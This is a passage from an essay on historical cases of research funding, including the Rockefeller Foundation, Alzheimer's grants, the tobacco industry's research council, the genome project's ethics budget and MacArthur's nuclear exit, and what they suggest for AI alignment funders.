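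By 1951 companies and public funders were actively pursuing molecular biology, and the Rockefeller Foundation closed its programme and shifted the money towards agriculture. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation establishes molecular biology* credits the foundation with establishing the field "almost singlehandedly". Philanthropy Roundtable is an association of donors, so it may be biased in their favour.

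Historians disagree about the Rockefeller Foundation's role in the rise of molecular biology. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* credits foundations, particularly Rockefeller's, with a vital early role. But the historian Pnina Abir-Am argues that Rockefeller money sped up the use of molecular methods across the life sciences without directly creating molecular biology. García Deister (2011), in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller*, extends the criticism to the operon model, an explanation of how bacteria switch genes on and off.

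Even on Abir-Am's account, Weaver had a large effect, and a panel representing all the sciences would probably not have agreed to neglect most of them. Weaver may also have succeeded partly because he funded techniques. A better way to measure molecules is useful whichever theory of heredity is right, so he didn't need to know the answer in advance. An alignment funder could take the same approach with tools for examining models, but would find it harder with a theory of what goals are.

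### Alzheimer's research

Most Alzheimer's research in the United States depends on funding from the National Institutes of Health, where outside scientists review proposals. The field therefore had many independent reviewers, but critics say they mostly believed the amyloid hypothesis, the theory that a build-up of a protein fragment called amyloid beta in the brain causes the disease. APM Reports (2019) found that grant money went overwhelmingly to this theory in the 1990s and early 2000s.

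In a 2019 investigation for the medical news site STAT, which The Free Press quotes at length, Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists with other ideas about Alzheimer's. They said believers in the amyloid theory had influenced which studies top journals published, who won grants and who got tenure. Some called them "a cabal", but Begley did not think they were organised or malicious. She concluded that they sincerely believed the theory and thought focusing on amyloid gave the best chance of finding an effective drug.

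A researcher writing for the Good Science Project describes how this could happen without a conspiracy. The researcher reviewed applications for the Alzheimer's Association and gave some very original ones high scores, but the association wanted the two reviewers of each application to agree on a compromise. Like averaging, this favours proposals that both reviewers find acceptable over those that only one finds exciting, a problem the S-process avoids.

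Believers in the amyloid hypothesis also had good reasons. In some families, inherited mutations that increase production of amyloid beta, or of its stickier forms, cause Alzheimer's in middle age. In Alzforum's *The Bad Medicine of Doctored* (2025), a geneticist whom critics named as a member of the cabal rejects the charge, saying that genetics was attractive because it did not assume any particular cause.

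After many failed trials, drugs that remove amyloid had some success. In a trial of about 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's, reported in 2022, patients who took lecanemab, one of these drugs, worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale over 18 months, 27% less than the 1.66 points for patients who took a placebo. Doctors disagree about whether patients would notice a difference of 0.45 points, and the drug can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. Since 2022, several drugs with other targets have failed to help patients in large trials, even though they acted on those targets as intended.

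These results weaken the claim that reviewers backed a worthless theory, but don't show that reviewers divided the money well. Amyloid could be one cause among several, or matter mainly before symptoms appear. Other approaches might have produced better drugs by now if scientists had spent 30 years on the basic research behind them. A reviewer in 2000 could have believed amyloid was the most likely cause and still thought the next $10 million would do more good elsewhere.

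For alignment, the worrying part is that thousands of reviewers in a large public system could lean the same way.

### Tobacco

American cigarette companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, in 1954, soon after studies linked smoking to lung cancer. Harmon McAllister, its former research head, described its work in testimony for the companies in the US District Court for the District of Columbia (*Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*). By 1999 the council had spent about $317 million. Most of it funded 1,335 grants to about 1,200 scientists, who produced at least 6,400 publications, many of them in leading journals.

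The council's review process looked respectable. An advisory board of scientists rated the applications, and the scientific director followed its advice closely. The first director, Clarence Cook Little, was a distinguished cancer researcher who had run the organisation that became the American Cancer Society.

The problem with the tobacco industry's research programme was the questions it funded. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* quotes internal documents from the industry's side. In 1958 the cigarette company Liggett & Myers noted that the board was supporting almost nothing directly related to smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 the law firm Covington & Burling described most of the research as "diffuse and of a broad, basic nature". Genetics was central to the programme, which suited the companies because an inherited tendency to cancer could shift some of the blame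 away from cigarettes.

The council did pay for some work on smoking. It spent about $12 million, less than 4% of the $317 million, on contracts with one laboratory for large experiments in which animals inhaled smoke. The $317 million excludes a separate set of "Special Projects", which the industry's lawyers helped choose.

Gordon Sato, who served on the advisory board, thought the use of research money mattered more than its source. In *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry* (2024), Sato jokes about a scientist with a machine in the basement that turns dirty money clean. His view is a reasonable defence of a single grant, and much of the biology was probably sound. But it doesn't address the combined effect of 1,335 grants, which let the companies say for decades that they were supporting research while the question of smoking remained open.

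Judge Gladys Kessler called the committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle". Her 2006 ruling, which she summarised in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2016), contained more than 4,000 findings of fact and held that the companies had run an illegal racketeering enterprise. A 1998 legal settlement had already dissolved the council, and the 2006 ruling barred the companies from rebuilding it in another form, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*

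The tobacco case goes further than the medical studies of sponsorship because the companies' own papers record their motives. Unlike cigarette companies, several AI companies openly warn that their products could be dangerous. But the tobacco case shows that honest reviewers can't correct a bias in the questions a sponsor is willing to consider. One way to check an AI company's grant programme for this bias is to look for obvious questions about the company's own conduct that are missing from its list of topics.

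### The Human Genome Project's ethics budget

Critics who want alignment funders to support neglected subjects sometimes suggest reserving part of the budget for them. The best-known precedent is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, which began in 1990. James Watson, who first led the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), promised to spend part of its money on ethical, legal and social studies. The NIH initially set aside about 3% of its budget for the project and soon raised this to 5%, which Congress made a legal minimum in 1993.

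Philosophers, lawyers and social scientists could apply for these grants without competing against geneticists. They studied the privacy of genetic records, how doctors should explain test results, and whether employers and insurers would discriminate against people with genes linked to disease. The programme outlived the project and trained a generation of specialists, so the reserved money created a field.

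The programme's effect on anything else is harder to see. A congressional committee complained in 1992 that it had no reliable way to turn research into policy. A working group was supposed to help with this, but its chair, Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996 over its lack of independence and resources, and officials soon replaced the group. Some critics thought scholars who depended on the genome project for money were unlikely to ask whether it should slow down.

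Supporters point to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which stops American employers and health insurers from using people's genetic information against them. Researchers from the programme helped document such discrimination. But patients' groups and prominent geneticists also campaigned for the law, and it came 18 years after the programme started. The law doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance.

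Five percent of what Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026 would be about $93 million, more than nine times the amount offered in the joint call for research on interacting AI systems. That would end a funding shortage in almost any small topic, but the genome project suggests that the money wouldn't make engineers or managers act on the results. The researchers would also need some authority, such as a right to have their objections answered before a company releases a model.

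### Nuclear security after MacArthur

For over 40 years, the MacArthur Foundation was one of the main supporters of independent work on reducing the risk of nuclear war. At the end of 2020 it decided to stop. It then spent a final $30 million, with the last payments at the end of 2023, according to its *A year of critical work and tough calls*. Its grantees had about three years to prepare, unlike those of FTX's Future Fund.

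Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that private donors gave the field about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million, or 32%. MacArthur estimated its own share at about 45%. Its withdrawal alarmed the field, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* shows. Toma expected a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", even though Longview Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety, planned to reduce the gap to $5 million by giving about $10 million a year.

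The best evidence of what followed is the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), based on interviews with 68 people. Ten core organisations received $12.8 million, half of the grant money in the evaluation. Nearly half of them found at least some replacement funding, but most still doubted they could carry on as before.

Newcomers seem to have suffered more. MacArthur spent $5.5 million of its final grants on bringing in new people and organisations, yet a few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. MacArthur spent another $4.3 million to encourage alternatives to deterrence, the theory that countries avoid nuclear war because they fear retaliation, but grantees had only about two years, too little time to produce much rigorous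 research.

These findings suggest that new ideas may not flourish when a dominant funder leaves. The evaluators reported that the same people had led the field for decades and that newcomers struggled to get established. When money became scarce, the established groups had reputations and other donors to fall back on. But the interviews ended only seven months after the last payments, and the foundation published the evaluation itself, so the long-term damage could be larger or smaller than it seemed.

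A funder's reasons for leaving a field may have little to do with the quality of the research. The MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* explains that the foundation's nuclear programme always had a time limit and that a review concluded it would not meet its goals in time. The foundation was also ending its other large programmes, on Nigeria, criminal justice and climate, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets*. Some people instead took MacArthur's departure as a sign that nuclear grants don't work. An outside evaluation had criticised its strategy on the materials used in bombs, but the evaluators warned readers not to apply this criticism to the wider field.

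Lost funding would be harder to replace in alignment. Longview planned to give two-thirds as much as MacArthur usually did. But if Coefficient Giving stopped, the other AI safety funders would have to more than double the $852 million they expect to give in 2026 to make up the loss.

### What each case supports

| Case | Claim it tests | What it supports | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | A few funders can stop a good idea | They can slow it down, and another funder can keep it alive | Computers may have been too weak for the idea to work much earlier |
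| Molecular biology | One opinionated funder can build a field | A large, patient bet can speed a field up | The field might have developed anyway |
| Alzheimer's | Reviewers who share a theory starve its rivals | Many separate judges can still favour one theory | The theory had good evidence, and rival drugs have failed too |
| Tobacco | Industry money steers research away from the industry's faults | Sponsors can do this even when scientists review the grants | Few industries have had so strong a motive to mislead |
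| Human Genome Project | A reserved share protects neglected questions | It creates experts and studies, but gives them little power | Its influence on later laws is hard to trace |
| Nuclear security | Depending on one funder is dangerous | Newcomers may lose most, even with three years' notice | The evidence ends soon after the money did |

### The selection problem

People remember that funders neglected neural networks, and that Rosenblatt ran short of money, because neural networks later became so important. Denicoff told Olazaran that researchers had often claimed they would have succeeded with one more year or another million dollars, but historians haven't written about most of those projects.

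Histories of rejected ideas can make funders look much worse than they are. Suppose funders reject 1,000 ideas, 20 of which would have worked. Ten of those 20 later succeed with someone else's money, and historians write about them, along with ten of the 980 bad ideas. Someone who reads all these histories will find 20 rejections, half of which were mistakes, even though only 2% of all the rejections were.

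The same reader will also miss the other ten good ideas, which never found another funder, so nobody knows they were good. Famous mistakes therefore exaggerate how often a rejection is wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how much a field has permanently lost.

Successes are similarly hard to interpret. Philanthropy Roundtable can list the discoveries that followed Weaver's grants, but to judge his approach we would also need to know about his disappointing grants and about foundations that made equally bold bets on fields that never developed. A good outcome also doesn't prove that a decision was wise. An idea with a 5% chance of success will sometimes succeed, but a funder with 20 better options would still have been right to turn it down.

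Historical cases are better evidence of how research funding can go wrong than of how often it does. The tobacco companies' documents prove that an industry can steer research through a respectable board, but they don't show how often other industries do this. To learn about rates, someone would have to track every application a funder received in a given year.

The tobacco council may have left suitable records. McAllister testified that it kept files on every application, including those it rejected, and that the public could read more than a million pages of its documents. If enough of the rejected applications are among those pages, a historian could test whether proposals about smoking did worse than others with similar scores. Alignment funders could make a much better study possible by keeping the applications they reject and checking every few years what became of them.

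### How alignment differs

Most of these fields had time to correct mistakes. Neural network research recovered, although 43 years passed between *Perceptrons* and the 2012 image contest. Many alignment funders think powerful AI may arrive within a few years, which would leave much less time for a second funder to notice a good idea.

If a rejected idea has a 10% chance each year of finding new support, its chance of finding it within 35 years is 1 − 0.9³⁵, or about 97%. Within five years, the chance is only 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and an idea that found support in the fifth year would arrive too late to be much use. A short deadline therefore strengthens the case for having several independent funders now. It also makes slow committees more harmful, so the extra funders would need to decide quickly.

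Alignment also lacks a test that everyone accepts. The ImageNet contest showed sceptics that neural networks worked, and clinical trials showed which Alzheimer's drugs worked. An alignment method can pass every test on today's models and fail on a more capable one, so a funder could back the wrong approach for years without a clear signal to stop.

Unlike any of the earlier funders, many alignment funders expect the subject of their field, AI, to take over much of the research. If AI agents can soon do a year of work in a few weeks, funders could test many ideas they would once have rejected, including some that earlier funders turned down. The scarce resources would then be computing power and people who can judge the results. Funders would also have to worry about whether the AI systems doing the research were trustworthy, especially if every group used the same few models.

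If all the main funders believe that powerful AI is close, none of them has much reason to support a theory that would take 15 years to develop or a student who needs six years to finish. This shared forecast could narrow the field as the shared theory did in Alzheimer's research, even if each funder reached it independently.

A funder can believe the forecast and still support some slow work. Say there is a 70% chance that powerful AI arrives before a slow project finishes, which would make the project worthless. If the project would otherwise do four times as much good as a quick one, its expected value is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, compared with 1 for the quick project. If the chance is 90%, the slow project's expected value falls to 0.4, and the quick one is better.
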